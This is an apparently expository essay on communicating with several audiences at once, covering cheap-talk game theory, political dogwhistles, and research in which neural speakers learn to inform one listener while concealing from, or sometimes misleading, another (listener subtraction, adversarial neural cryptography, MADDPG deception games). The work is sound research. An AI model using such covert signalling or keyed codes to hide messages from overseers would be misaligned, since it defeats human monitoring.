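Mutual discipline worked almost as the theory predicts. Speakers told the truth 43% and 63% of the time in the two corresponding private games, and 94% of the time in public. Under subversion, truth-telling fell, as predicted, from 97% in private with A to 80% in public. In all ten such comparisons, speakers' behaviour changed or stayed the same as the theory predicted.

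Listeners were less predictable. In one-sided discipline, B should have trusted the speaker because A was there. But B chose the opposite of what the message recommended in 83% of rounds, although the message was nearly always true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that people in this role considered only their own conflict with the speaker and forgot about A. But people with the same payoffs acted on the message 56% of the time in private and 69% of the time in subversion, so forgetting about A can't fully explain this.

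The subversion results suggest that it is hard to inform only A with a public message. Listeners couldn't see the coin, so we assume that they were equally likely to follow true and false messages. On that assumption, A, whom the speaker wanted to help, chose correctly in about a third of rounds, which is worse than guessing. B, whom the speaker wanted to mislead, chose correctly in about 61%, which is better than guessing. A knew that the speaker had a reason to lie and overreacted by reversing the message, whereas the theory recommends ignoring a worthless message.

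Mistakes became rarer with practice, mainly in games where a listener who considered only their own relationship with the speaker would misjudge the game as a whole. Each public game provided only 64 rounds. A lie in the subversion game earned just 5 points, or 20 cents, so some of the excess honesty may reflect a dislike of lying that higher stakes would overcome. However, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016) also found that speakers revealed more than the theory predicts, in an experiment that gave them an incentive to understate the size of a market to two firms that might enter it. The listeners noticed this, but they used the information so poorly that their entry decisions were no more efficient than without any communication.

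### Saying some of it in private

With only two states, a speaker who doesn't randomise must reveal everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov returned to a continuous scale, where the speaker can reveal part of what she knows. In the shop example, their model gives the manager a bread supplier as well, and both deliveries depend on the same level of need. The gap between what the manager wants to receive and what a supplier wants to deliver can differ between the two suppliers.

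If she cares equally about both deliveries, only the average gap matters for a public announcement. Subversion occurs, for example, when the fruit supplier's gap is 0 and the bread supplier's is 0.5. The average is 0.25, so she can convey nothing in public, although she could tell the fruit supplier everything in private. Mutual discipline occurs when the gaps are −0.5 and 0.5. The average is then zero, so she can announce her exact need to both, although neither would believe her in private.

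Public and private messages together can do better than either alone. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, the gaps are 0 and 0.25. The manager first announces publicly whether her need is above or below 0.732. If it is above, she also gives the fruit supplier the exact figure in private; otherwise she tells him nothing more. Her average loss, measured in squared misses, is 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public arrangement and 0.146 for the best purely private one.

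After saying "low" publicly, she keeps the exact figure from the fruit supplier, even though his interests match hers, so that the bread supplier can believe her. If she always gave the fruit supplier the exact figure, the announcement would affect only the bread supplier. His interests differ from hers just enough that he could not trust it, because she would say "low" whenever it suited her. Withholding the figure deters her from doing this, because saying "low" then leads to a badly judged fruit delivery. The arrangement is fragile because, once she has said "low", she and the fruit supplier would both benefit from talking again in private. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that one might find it unnatural for the two to stay silent.

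In another example, two listeners end up with different information even though their interests are identical. A firm meets its lender privately only when business is very good or very bad, and tells the lender which. Shareholders see that they met but don't know what was said, so they learn that conditions are extreme but not in which direction. This selective disclosure depends on the firm being able to speak to the lender privately.

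### Three states and mutual subversion

With three states, honesty can be possible with each listener in private but not with both in public. McLean (2008) found this in a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, and called it mutual subversion. It cannot occur in Farrell and Gibbons's two-state model or in Goltsman and Pavlov's model.

Her example is a fundraiser who approaches two sponsors about one of three projects. Sponsor A loves project 1, accepts project 2 and would try to wreck project 3. Sponsor B has the opposite preferences. McLean states the conditions as signs and inequalities, and these numbers satisfy them:

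| Actual project | Fundraiser's gain if A knows and acts on it | If B knows and acts on it | If both do |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

A sponsor who prepares for the wrong project brings the fundraiser neither gain nor loss. Suppose also that an unsure sponsor prepares for project 2 if it is still possible, and otherwise for the project she opposes. In private, the fundraiser can tell A when it is project 1 and stay vague otherwise, and do the same with B for project 3, so that each sponsor learns something true.

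Admitting to project 1 or project 3 in public would lose the fundraiser 1 point, so the fundraiser would rather be vague. The remaining option is to announce project 2 when it is true and otherwise say "not project 2". On hearing "not project 2", A would prepare to fight project 3 and B would prepare to fight project 1, and one of them would be right. The fundraiser would therefore do better to claim project 2 every time, so that claim isn't credible either, and the public meeting produces only babble.

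A two-state model can't represent this case because revealing one state also reveals the other. On Goltsman and Pavlov's scale, a speaker can be vague, but each supplier always wants to deliver a fixed amount more or less than the manager needs. McLean's sponsors disagree about which facts they would welcome, which seems closer to politics. She also shows that a larger audience can restore honesty. A politician who would otherwise tell voters whatever they want to hear may become credible only if both foreign investors and the European Union are also listening.

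### Same words, different knowledge

A public message cannot inform one listener and not another in any of these models. The listeners start with the same beliefs, know the same language and hear the same words, so they reach the same conclusion about the state. They can still act differently, as the boss's two employees would if an honest announcement led one of them to leave.

A small change to the subversion game removes the obstacle. Suppose the speaker and A tossed another coin yesterday, and B doesn't know how it landed. Today the speaker announces either "same as yesterday" or "different from yesterday". A remembers yesterday's result and so learns today's. B understands the words and may even know how the scheme works, but heads and tails remain equally likely to her.

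With the payoffs from the first table, the speaker earns 10 points from A and an average of 7.5 from B, who has to guess. The total is 17.5, compared with 12.5 for babbling and 10 for a truth that both listeners believe. The speaker has no reason to lie, because a false message would mislead A and make no difference to B. This is concealment in the strict sense, and honesty towards A is credible again because B can't interpret the message.

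People can also use shared memories to inform one listener and not another. In *Concealing One's Meaning from Overhearers*, Clark and Schaefer (1987) asked pairs of friends to identify pictures of campus landmarks in front of another student, who was not supposed to understand. The friends relied on knowledge they shared and the overhearer lacked, which the paper calls private keys. For example, "where we met your brother" identifies a fountain to a friend who remembers the meeting, but could mean almost anywhere to the overhearer. A private key fails if the overhearer has the same knowledge, and friends who study on the same campus as the overhearer may easily misjudge what that person knows.

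Strangers have no shared memories, but they may belong to the same group. Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, modelled signals that like-minded people understand and others miss, such as in-jokes. Openly declaring one's views reaches more potential friends but also offends people one may have to get along with. They examined when avoiding that offence outweighs the loss of potential friends who miss the covert signal.

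A formula much cruder than their model shows the trade-off. Let $p$ be the share of hearers who are like-minded, $g$ the speaker's gain from each of them who understands, and $c$ the cost of each opponent who does. An open remark earns $pg - (1-p)c$ per hearer on average. If a covert remark reaches a fraction $r$ of the like-minded and none of the opponents, it earns $rpg$. Covert speech is then better when

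$$(1-p)\,c > (1-r)\,p\,g.$$

If 60% of hearers are like-minded, half of those understand the hint and $g$ is 1, the speaker should hint whenever the harm from offending an opponent, $c$, is greater than 0.75. A speaker who can avoid opponents has a low $c$ and less reason to hint.

A dogwhistle is a phrase that sounds ordinary to most of the public but has an additional meaning for a particular group. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people's goodness, idealism and faith. Many evangelical Christians would have recognised the words from the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood", while other listeners heard a slightly old-fashioned compliment. Bush's speechwriter Michael Gerson denied that such phrases were code words, which is hard to disprove because a religious speaker might use the language of hymns without intending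 to exclude anyone.

A politician who uses a dogwhistle avoids what Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. An open appeal to one group would lose more votes elsewhere than it gained, so the politician uses a phrase that only that group recognises as an appeal. The phrase need not be false, or even misleading on its surface. It works only while the two audiences interpret it differently, so it stops working once journalists explain it to the public.

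## How is a speaker trained to reach one fixed listener and not another?

A political dogwhistle works because two audiences already interpret the same words differently and the politician knows how. Singh and colleagues tested whether a speaker could discover such a difference by trial and error. They gave two listeners different views of the same pictures and rewarded the speaker when the first listener found the target and the second didn't. They didn't tell the speaker how the views differed. They call the method listener subtraction because the reward is the first listener's score minus the second's.

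### A speaker with one trainable part

The speaker looks at a picture and writes a short English caption. It has three parts:

1. CLIP, a vision model that learned to match pictures with captions, divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 256 cells.
2. An adapter turns these into 32 vectors of the kind that a language model uses to represent words.
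3. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters treats the 32 vectors as the beginning of a text and continues it with up to 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Only the adapter learns. It is a single attention layer. If $E(x)$ stands for the 256 cell vectors of picture $x$, stacked as rows, the adapter computes

$$K = E(x)W_K, \qquad V = E(x)W_V, \qquad A(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{32}}\right)V$$

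Each of the 32 rows of $Q$ works as a search pattern. The softmax function converts the match between a pattern and each cell into weights that add up to 1, and the output for that pattern is the weighted average of the rows of $V$. Training can therefore change which parts of the picture matter and how they become input for the language model, but not the language model itself. The three matrices $Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ hold just under 1.6 million numbers, less than 0.1% of the speaker's parameters. Language drift got worse when the researchers trained more than the adapter.

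The adapter was trained on ordinary captioned pictures before the first game. The speaker can therefore already describe pictures when play begins, and it only has to learn from the game what to mention and what to leave out.

### Two copies of one listener

Both listeners are copies of ALIGN, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. A listener scores each of the four candidates and picks the one with the highest score. The intended listener sees the pictures as they are, while the excluded listener sees altered versions:

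| What the excluded listener sees | Pictures | What the speaker should learn |
|---|---|---|
| The top-right quarter, enlarged | Two coloured garments, one at the top right and one at the bottom left | Name only the bottom-left garment |
| A heavily blurred picture | One coloured garment | Name the garment but not its colour |
| A greyscale picture | One coloured garment | Name the colour but not the garment |
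| A greyscale picture | Photographs of everyday scenes | Name colours but not objects |

The garments come from Fashion-MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, which Singh and colleagues tinted in eight colours. The photographs come from COCO, another standard dataset. The researchers chose listeners that differ in what they can see because this makes success easy to measure by counting colour words and clothing words.

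A round has four steps:

1. The speaker sees the target, but not the distractors, and writes a caption.
2. The program adds three distractors, drawn at random from the same batch of 128 pictures.
3. Each listener reads the caption and picks one of the four candidates.
4. The speaker receives its reward, and REINFORCE updates the adapter.

With $|m|$ for the number of words in the caption, the reward is

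$$R = S_{\text{intended}} - S_{\text{excluded}} - \lambda\,|m|$$

The penalty $\lambda$ was 0.003 per word for clothes and 0.0003 for photographs. The researchers also tried 0.03, which would subtract 0.3 from the reward for a ten-word caption. The untrained speaker's reward from the difference between the colour and greyscale listeners was only 0.089, so with that penalty the speaker would have learned little except to be brief.

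Freezing the listeners prevents the speaker and the intended listener from developing a private code. If both could learn, they might come to use "banana" for a red shoe, and their score would rise while their captions stopped being English. Freezing also keeps the listeners' understanding of English identical, so the speaker can gain only from what one of them can see and the other can't.

### Clothes

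With the cropped listener, the share of captions that named the bottom-left garment rose from 29% to 60%, while the share that named the top-right one fell from 31% to 14%. For example, the caption "A set of shoes and a t-shirt" became "a t-shirt". The intended listener stayed about as accurate as before, and the excluded listener's accuracy fell to chance (25%).

The blurred listener produced a similar result. The speaker mentioned colours in 56% of its captions before training and in 0.4% afterwards. For example, "the yellow jacket with a black hood" became "a hooded jacket". The speaker was no worse at recognising clothes, since about 70% of the captions that contained a clothing word had the right one both before and after training.

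The greyscale listener was harder to exclude. The speaker soon stopped naming garments and named colours instead, but it often chose the wrong colour, so at first both listeners became less accurate. Dropping the garment probably helped immediately because it removed the excluded listener's only useful clue, whereas the speaker needed more training to name the right colour for each picture. Between iterations 2,500 and 25,000, the speaker slowly got better at naming colours and the intended listener's accuracy recovered. By the end of that period, after the speaker had written 3.2 million captions, its captions all mentioned a colour and none mentioned a garment. For example, its caption for the yellow jacket was just "yellow".

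A rough calculation shows why "yellow" beats "yellow jacket". Suppose the eight colours and ten kinds of garment are equally common, and both listeners make perfect use of whatever they can see. If a fraction $p$ of all pictures fits the caption, a listener that guesses among the fitting candidates finds the target with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^4}{4p}$$

For "yellow", $p$ is 1/8 for the intended listener, and the excluded listener has to guess among all four. For "yellow jacket", $p$ is 1/80 for the intended listener and 1/10 for the excluded listener.

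| Caption | Intended listener | Excluded listener | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "yellow jacket" | 98% | 86% | 0.12 |
| "yellow" | 83% | 25% | 0.58 |

With the shorter caption, the intended listener loses 15 percentage points, because a distractor is sometimes yellow too, while the excluded listener loses 61. The trained speaker achieved a difference of 0.422, almost three quarters of what perfect colour naming would give.

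### Was anyone deceived?

With cropped and blurred pictures, the excluded listener ended at chance level, so the speaker concealed the target but did not mislead the listener. With greyscale pictures, Singh and colleagues describe the excluded listener as being at chance in their main text, but note in an appendix that it finished below chance, which means the captions steered it towards wrong pictures.

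They suspect that the word "background", which the speaker sometimes added to a colour, misled the excluded listener. That listener may have favoured whichever picture had the most background. A high-heeled shoe, for example, leaves more of the picture black than a jacket does. The intended listener could still use the colour, so the extra word wouldn't have confused it. The penalty for an extra word was only 0.003, so even a slight effect on the excluded listener would have outweighed it.

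Under the behavioural definition used so far, this is a very weak case of deception. "Background" is true of every picture, and the speaker couldn't see the distractors, so it couldn't aim at a particular wrong picture. The researchers regard the effect as a quirk of the dataset.

### Photographs

On COCO, the speaker began with captions such as "person in front of a bicycle". Both listeners did well with these, and their accuracies differed by only 0.003. For nearly 20,000 iterations, the speaker changed approach repeatedly with little success. It then switched abruptly to colours, and the bicycle caption became "red and white". The share of captions that mentioned a colour rose from 3% to 99%, and the difference in accuracy reached 0.156.

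The switch may have been sudden because a partial change brings the speaker little reward. If the speaker adds "red" to "bicycle", the greyscale listener can still find the bicycle, so the speaker has to stop naming the object and start naming a useful colour at the same time.

Both listeners ended up far less accurate than they had been at the start. Many photographs contain some red and some white, so these words often fail to identify the right one. Colour words can also reveal too much, because certain objects tend to have certain colours. "Green", for instance, may suggest grass, which is recognisable without colour.

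The reward doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the difference between the listeners' scores. A speaker receives 0.156 if its listeners score 95% and 79.4%, and also if they score 45% and 29.4%. Giving the intended listener's success more weight would encourage the speaker to make itself understood, but the weight can't rise much before the speaker does better by informing both listeners. Suppose the switch to colours lowered the intended listener's score by 40 percentage points. If that listener's success counted 1.4 times as much as the excluded listener's, the speaker would do slightly better to keep its original captions, which both listeners understood. Farrell and Gibbons's model has the same narrow border between informing everyone and informing no one, although here the speaker has something to gain at the border itself.

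### Prompting the speaker instead

A cheaper way to steer a language model is to write the beginning of the caption for it. Singh and colleagues tried ten such openings for the greyscale listener, each with and without a space at the end. The best ones helped, but much less than training did:

| Speaker | Accuracy difference on coloured clothes | Accuracy difference on COCO |
|---|---:|---:|
| No prompt | 0.089 | 0.003 |
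| Best prompt | 0.174 | 0.019 |
| Listener subtraction | 0.422 | 0.156 |

The results varied erratically with the wording. "The color of this image is" was the best opening for clothes, but on COCO it made the difference slightly negative. "Color:" produced a colour word in 97% of captions for clothes, but adding a space after the colon reduced this to 30%. The speaker often responded to "Color:" with a list of colours, of which only the first was right. For the cropped listener, "bottom left:" led the speaker to name the bottom-left garment 36% of the time and the top-right one 38%.

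These prompts are a weak baseline by current standards, because the language model only continued text. A modern assistant could follow an instruction to mention only colours. But whoever writes that instruction must already know that colour is what separates the listeners, whereas the speaker trained with listener subtraction learned this from the rewards.

### From clothes to photographs

Singh and colleagues also took the speaker that had learned from coloured clothes and showed it COCO photographs without further training. It used more colour words than the original captioning model and separated the listeners better, about as well as the best prompt.

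But the speaker trained with eight colours overused "red". The word appeared in nearly twice as many of its captions as in those of the speaker trained on COCO, including captions for pictures with no red in them. The researchers suspect this is because the eight colours contain slightly more red than blue or green, averaging 144 for red, 128 for blue and 112 for green on a scale from 0 to 255. When they trained another speaker with 360 evenly spaced hues, it did better on every measure and overtook the best prompt. It still used "red" a little too often, so the imbalance in the eight colours probably doesn't fully explain the overuse.

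A speaker can thus carry its habit of naming colours from one set of pictures to another, along with any preference it picked up by accident in training.

### What each part of the reward contributes

Singh and colleagues tested whether the second listener was necessary by training speakers for the intended listener alone. To test whether the distractors were necessary, they kept both listeners but replaced the difference in accuracy with the difference between the two listeners' ALIGN scores for the target. This reward depends on how closely each listener matches the caption to the target, regardless of the distractors.

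| Training | Names bottom-left garment (crop) | Names top-right garment (crop) | Names a colour (greyscale, clothes) | Names any garment (greyscale, clothes) | Names a colour (greyscale, COCO) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29% | 31% | 56% | 64% | 3% |
| One listener | 48% | 47% | 95% | 75% | 10% |
| Two listeners, no distractors | 36% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Two listeners with distractors | 60% | 14% | 100% | 0% | 99% |

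A speaker trained with one listener becomes more informative about everything. It names both garments more often, and adds colours while still naming the clothes. It has an incentive to leave information out only when there is a second listener.

The speaker trained without distractors scores almost as well as the full version in the greyscale columns, but it learned to give the same colour for every picture. Any colour word presumably fits a coloured picture a little better than a grey one, so the speaker could widen the gap between the two scores without describing the particular target. This doesn't work with distractors, because a word that fits all four candidates equally doesn't help a listener choose between them.

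Singh and colleagues used a measure of colour diversity to detect the problem. The measure is close to zero when a speaker repeats itself. On clothes, it was 0.005 without distractors and 0.015 with them. On COCO, it was 0.018 without distractors and 0.033 with them, though the result with distractors varied a lot between runs.

Removing the distractors made the result worse in three of the four conditions. The exception was blur, where the speaker named the right garment in 71% of captions, compared with 42% under the full reward. Many captions still mentioned a colour, but it was always the same one, so the colour gave neither listener any information.

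### How much English survived

The captions mostly remained readable, but some ended in a stray "and" or repeated a phrase. The researchers used a small version of GPT-3 to calculate how predictable each token was. For the greyscale listener on clothes, the average log-likelihood per token barely changed, from −4.13 to −4.23. The wording became less predictable for the cropped listener, where the average fell from −4.16 to −7.14, and for the blurred one, where it fell from −4.13 to −8.38.

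Singh and colleagues consider these values close enough to those of the reference captions, −5.82 and −7.67. But for single garments, the reference captions are labels such as "red pullover", which set a low standard for natural English. The score can also improve when the speaker keeps repeating itself, as happened in one COCO run, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict.

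### From eyesight to knowledge

Singh and colleagues list several limitations. They used only two listeners, and their method requires someone to find listeners that differ in the desired respect. Their listeners differed only in what they could see, whereas people who play Dixit mostly exploit differences in what others know. The speaker needed thousands of iterations, while a person needs only a few rounds. No human took part as a listener.

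A speaker can also adapt to a listener by calculation instead of training. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024), speakers calculate how a model of the listener would respond to every possible message and favour the ones that work. The games are cooperative, but the same calculation could subtract a second listener's chance of success. The calculation is feasible for messages of one or two words but quickly becomes impossible as they lengthen to whole sentences.

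More recent work on Dixit has mostly tested large models without training them on the game. In *Can They Dixit?*, Balepur, Nguyen and Ki (2025) had five models play 20 full games. GPT-4o averaged 29 points and the weakest model 19, compared with 9 for a player that chose at random. The three researchers then played three games against GPT-4o mini, which averaged 22 points and beat one researcher. Three games is a tiny sample, and the scores include points for voting and for attracting votes, so they don't show how well the model gives clues.

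The models' clues averaged 11 tokens and usually described the card, as in "Child reaching for the moon", while the people averaged under four and preferred allusions such as "Rapunzel".

Kommers and colleagues compared clues from six open models with the clues that people had given for the same cards in 350 rounds of Dixit. As their main measure, they had two language models rate every clue as too vague, calibrated or too specific, after checking that these ratings agreed with a human panel's about as well as the panellists agreed with one another. They didn't use the Dixit score for this because lucky guesses distort it. If four voters each choose at random among four cards, there is a 68% chance that some but not all of them are right, so a meaningless clue would usually win the round.

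Given only the rules, the models were too specific in 28% to 93% of their clues, compared with 2% for people. A longer prompt told them to consider how the others would interpret the clue, use figurative language and aim for two of the four players. This brought Gemma 3 up to the human level, with 98% of its clues calibrated. It didn't make the models use cultural references, which appeared in about 4% of their clues and 43% of the human ones. (People had an advantage here, because they chose their own cards, often with a clue already in mind.)

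Gemma's clue for the woman in the blue cloak was "Lost in quiet contemplation". It could win a round of Dixit, because some players will happen to pick the right card and others won't. Under a listener-dependent reward, its average reward would be zero unless the intended listener had some reason to interpret it better than the others, as someone who knows *Frozen* would with "Let it go".

A reference like this would be less useful with language models as the audience, since nearly all of them have been trained on text about *Frozen*. This may partly explain the results of *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), in which seven models played 100 four-player games modelled on Dixit. Depending on the model, the other three players all found the card after 52% to 76% of clues. For a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department", a pun that gives the card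 away.

To create a difference in knowledge, the researchers then gave two copies of the same model a set of stories and told each that the other had them too. These two played with two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had never seen the stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a good clue for a card with a turkey on it by alluding to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories. For the strongest models, the share of clues that everyone understood fell by 30% to 50%, but they still scored only about half of what was possible as storytellers. They often referred to a story in words that also described the card, so players who had never read the story could still find the card.

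In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 shared the stories, but in some games they were not told this. Their memory of the previous three rounds gave them a chance to infer it.

| Model | Told that the other knows the stories? | Clues that used a story | Reasoning showed awareness of this | Points as storyteller |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
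| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories when it didn't know that the other player had them. Gemini kept using them and scored at least as well, although its written reasoning almost never mentioned shared knowledge. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the stories were simply influencing its clues. A speaker can therefore do well at reaching one listener and not another without working out what each one knows. The same is true of the speaker that learned to say "yellow", which never saw the excluded listener's greyscale pictures and had only its rewards to learn from.

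## What changes when the excluded listener learns as well?

Singh and colleagues used frozen listeners in their experiment. The greyscale listener finished below chance, probably because the word "background" led it to choose the wrong pictures, and it could not learn to stop relying on the word. An adaptive listener could, which limits what a speaker can gain by misleading it.

### Why misdirection rarely lasts

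Suppose a game has $k$ candidates, each equally likely to be the target. A listener can always ignore the message and guess, so once it has learned the best response to the speaker's protocol, it does at least as well as chance on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{excluded}}] \ge \frac{1}{k} \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{intended}} - S_{\text{excluded}}] \le 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

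Perfect concealment already earns $1 - 1/k$, so misleading such a listener brings the speaker nothing extra.

A misled listener can even do better than guessing, because a message that reliably points to the wrong candidate is informative. If the listener's choice is right with probability $q < 1/k$, it can pick one of the other candidates at random instead and be right with probability

$$\frac{1-q}{k-1} > \frac{1}{k}$$

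A listener whose choice is always wrong would raise its success to a third this way if there were four candidates, and would always be right if there were two.

The bound holds only for a listener that has adapted to the speaker's current protocol. A frozen listener never adapts, and a slow one may not adapt in time if the speaker keeps changing its protocol. A listener may also keep following messages that are sometimes false because the rest are useful. Suppose a speaker with four candidates names the target in 90% of rounds and a distractor in the other 10%, and the listener can't tell these rounds apart. The listener is right 90% of the time if it follows the messages and 25% of the time if it ignores them, so it should follow them, even though it will be wrong in every round with a false message. Its average accuracy is far above chance, but the speaker can send the false messages in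 the rounds that matter most.

### When both listeners learn equally well

Let $I$ stand for everything a listener knows when it chooses, including the message. Its best choice is the candidate that is most likely to be the target given $I$, so the most it can achieve on average is

$$V(I) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a P(t = a \mid I)\right]$$

If the intended and excluded listeners have the same information, $V(I)$ is the same for both. Once both have learned to make the best use of that information, the speaker's reward is zero under every protocol. The speaker can earn more only if the intended listener knows more than the excluded one or makes better use of what it knows.

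A shared key or a clearer view of the candidates gives the intended listener more information, and the excluded listener can't make up for that with practice. When the speaker announced "same as yesterday", yesterday's coin toss was the key, and it gave A the largest advantage over B that the bound allows. The key has to vary, because if yesterday's coin always landed heads, B would soon learn what "same" meant.

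The intended listener also gains an advantage from more training, faster learning or a better model of the other agents, but only until the excluded listener catches up. *Seq2Seq Mimic Games* (2018) studied two types of agent exchanging messages with an interrogator. It similarly concluded that agents in adversarial conditions may learn to communicate under favourable circumstances, such as having a computational advantage.

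### A moving target

While the listeners are still learning, a speaker can profit from changing its code. Imagine a game with two candidates, two symbols and no key. If the speaker and the intended listener swap the meanings of the symbols, the excluded listener is wrong in every round until it adjusts. The table shows what happens if they swap every 100 rounds:

| Rounds the excluded listener needs to adjust | Its success | Speaker's average reward |
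|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 40 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 80 | 20% | 0.8 |

The slowest of these listeners would do better to ignore the messages, which would give it 50%. The example favors the speaker because it assumes that the intended listener adjusts at once, when in practice that listener also has to learn the new code.

Learning agents create this difficulty for one another even if nobody changes the code on purpose. Each agent learns from results that depend on the other agents' behavior, which is also changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Many algorithms make it worse by storing past rounds in a replay buffer and training on them repeatedly. If a symbol used to mean "red" and now means "blue", the listener keeps learning the old meaning from the stored rounds.

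### Sixteen bits and a key

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained a speaker and two listeners together. Each round starts with a random 16-bit text and a random 16-bit key. The speaker sees both and sends 16 numbers between −1 and 1. The intended listener receives these numbers and the key, while the excluded listener receives only the numbers. Both listeners try to reconstruct the text. Because the numbers are continuous, error signals can flow back through them to the speaker.

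If $E_{\text{intended}}$ and $E_{\text{excluded}}$ are the numbers of bits that the listeners get wrong, the speaker and the intended listener try to minimise

$$E_{\text{intended}} + \left(\frac{8 - E_{\text{excluded}}}{8}\right)^2$$

The second term is zero if the excluded listener gets 8 of the 16 bits wrong, as it would by guessing. It is 0.06 if that listener gets 6 wrong, and 1 if it gets none or all of them wrong. The term therefore doesn't reward the speaker for pushing the excluded listener below chance. Abadi and Andersen chose this design because a listener that got every bit wrong could get every bit right in the next iteration by flipping its answers. *Learning Secured Modulation With Deep Adversarial Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar three-network design and also aims for chance, by holding the excluded listener's mean loss at 0.5.

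Training alternated between the two sides, with two batches of examples for the excluded listener for every one given to the speaker and intended listener. In one successful run, the intended listener soon understood the messages well, but the excluded listener was gradually learning to read them too. Around step 10,000, the speaker and intended listener began to reverse its progress, and by about step 15,000 they had largely succeeded. Abadi and Andersen suggest that such a pair may begin with a trivial code, like replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and then find codes that make better use of the key once the excluded listener learns to break the first one. If so, the pair is ahead at first only because the excluded listener hasn't learned the code yet, and later because it can't get the key.

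Six of the 20 runs failed during training. For the other 14, the researchers trained new excluded listeners from scratch on the finished speaker's messages, and these got 6.1 of the 16 bits wrong on average. The researchers counted a run as successful if the excluded listener got at least 6 bits wrong and the intended listener at most 0.05, and 10 of the 20 runs met this standard. The standard is lenient, since guessing would get 8 wrong on average. An excluded listener that gets 6 wrong has learned something from the message, so even the successful runs may have concealed the text only partly.

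Abadi and Andersen also tried a version with a public key, which all three agents see, and a secret key known only to the intended listener. In most runs, a new excluded listener learned to read the messages nearly as well as the intended one, but in one run the encryption withstood it. Real public-key encryption relies on the excluded listener's limited computing power as well as its missing information, because working out the secret key from the public key is possible in principle but takes far too much computation. The networks in this experiment were too simple to learn the kind of arithmetic that makes this so difficult.

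Their last experiment is closer to selective disclosure. The speaker receives three related numbers, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and publishes an estimate of a fourth, $D$, which should be as accurate as possible without revealing anything about $C$. For example, the three numbers might be facts about a customer, and $D$ a prediction of what the customer will do. The speaker also sends an encrypted message that helps the intended listener estimate $D$ more accurately.

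Early in training, the excluded listener estimated $C$ better than a network that knew only $C$'s distribution. This advantage then fell to zero, while the public estimate of $D$ became almost as accurate as the intended listener's. The excluded listener could therefore learn something true about $D$ without learning anything useful about $C$.

### Two messages and a key

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reduces the encryption game to a choice between two possible texts. The speaker and the intended listener share a random key, and both lose reward when the excluded listener reconstructs the text. An excluded listener that guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so the intended listener's accuracy can be at most 50 percentage points higher.

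The researchers wanted to test MADDPG, a training method meant to cope with non-stationarity. Each agent has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward those actions will bring. The policy sees only what the agent itself can see. During training, however, the critic also sees the observations and actions of all the other agents. With $s$ for the state, $a_i$ for the agents' actions and $\pi_i$ for their policies,

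$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$$

What happens next depends on the agents' actions, and their policies affect it only through those actions. The prediction problem therefore stays stable for a critic that receives all the actions, even while the policies change.

DDPG, the method Lowe and colleagues used for comparison, gives each critic only its own agent's information. The difference matters even in a cooperative game, with no adversary. When a speaker had to guide a listener to one of three coloured landmarks, the listener reached the target 84% of the time with MADDPG and 32% with DDPG.

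For the game with a key, the researchers trained each side with each method:

| Trained with MADDPG instead of DDPG | Intended listener's success | Excluded listener's success | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both sides | 96.5% | 52.1% | 44.4 |
| Only the speaker and intended listener | 96.8% | 44.4% | 52.4 |
| Only the excluded listener | 65.3% | 64.3% | 1.0 |
| Neither side | 92.7% | 67.6% | 25.1 |

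When both sides used MADDPG, the excluded listener was close to chance and the difference was close to the bound. When the excluded listener used the weaker method, it fell so far below chance that reversing every answer would have given it 55.6%, and the difference slightly exceeded 50 points. This looks like mild misdirection of a listener that hadn't caught up, although the table doesn't show how much results varied across the ten training runs.

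A key gives the intended listener no advantage if the agents don't learn to use it. When the speaker and intended listener learned with DDPG and the excluded listener learned with MADDPG, the two listeners succeeded about equally often, although only the intended listener had the key.

*Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a later test of the same task, in which a method's success depended on when it was measured. The excluded listener always used MADDPG, while the speaker and intended listener used various methods. Three of these did better than MADDPG early in training. As the excluded listener improved, two of the three lost reward, while the third, F2DDPG, kept its reward high.

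### Eavesdropping on movement

An adversary can also learn from what agents do. In another of Lowe and colleagues' games, a team of agents knows which of several landmarks is the target, and an adversary must infer it by watching them. The team's reward rises when any of its members gets close to the target and falls when the adversary does. With two agents and two landmarks, the agents learned to cover both, so their positions no longer revealed which one was the target.

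When everyone used MADDPG, the team reached the target in 94.4% of episodes and the adversary in 39.2%. With four agents and four landmarks, the figures were 81.5% and 28.3%. Lowe and colleagues call this physical deception, but covering every landmark is mainly concealment, since it gives the adversary no reason to prefer a wrong landmark to the right one. The adversary's 39.2% success rate doesn't show that it was misled, because an adversary that stops between the landmarks also fails, which can bring its success rate below one half.

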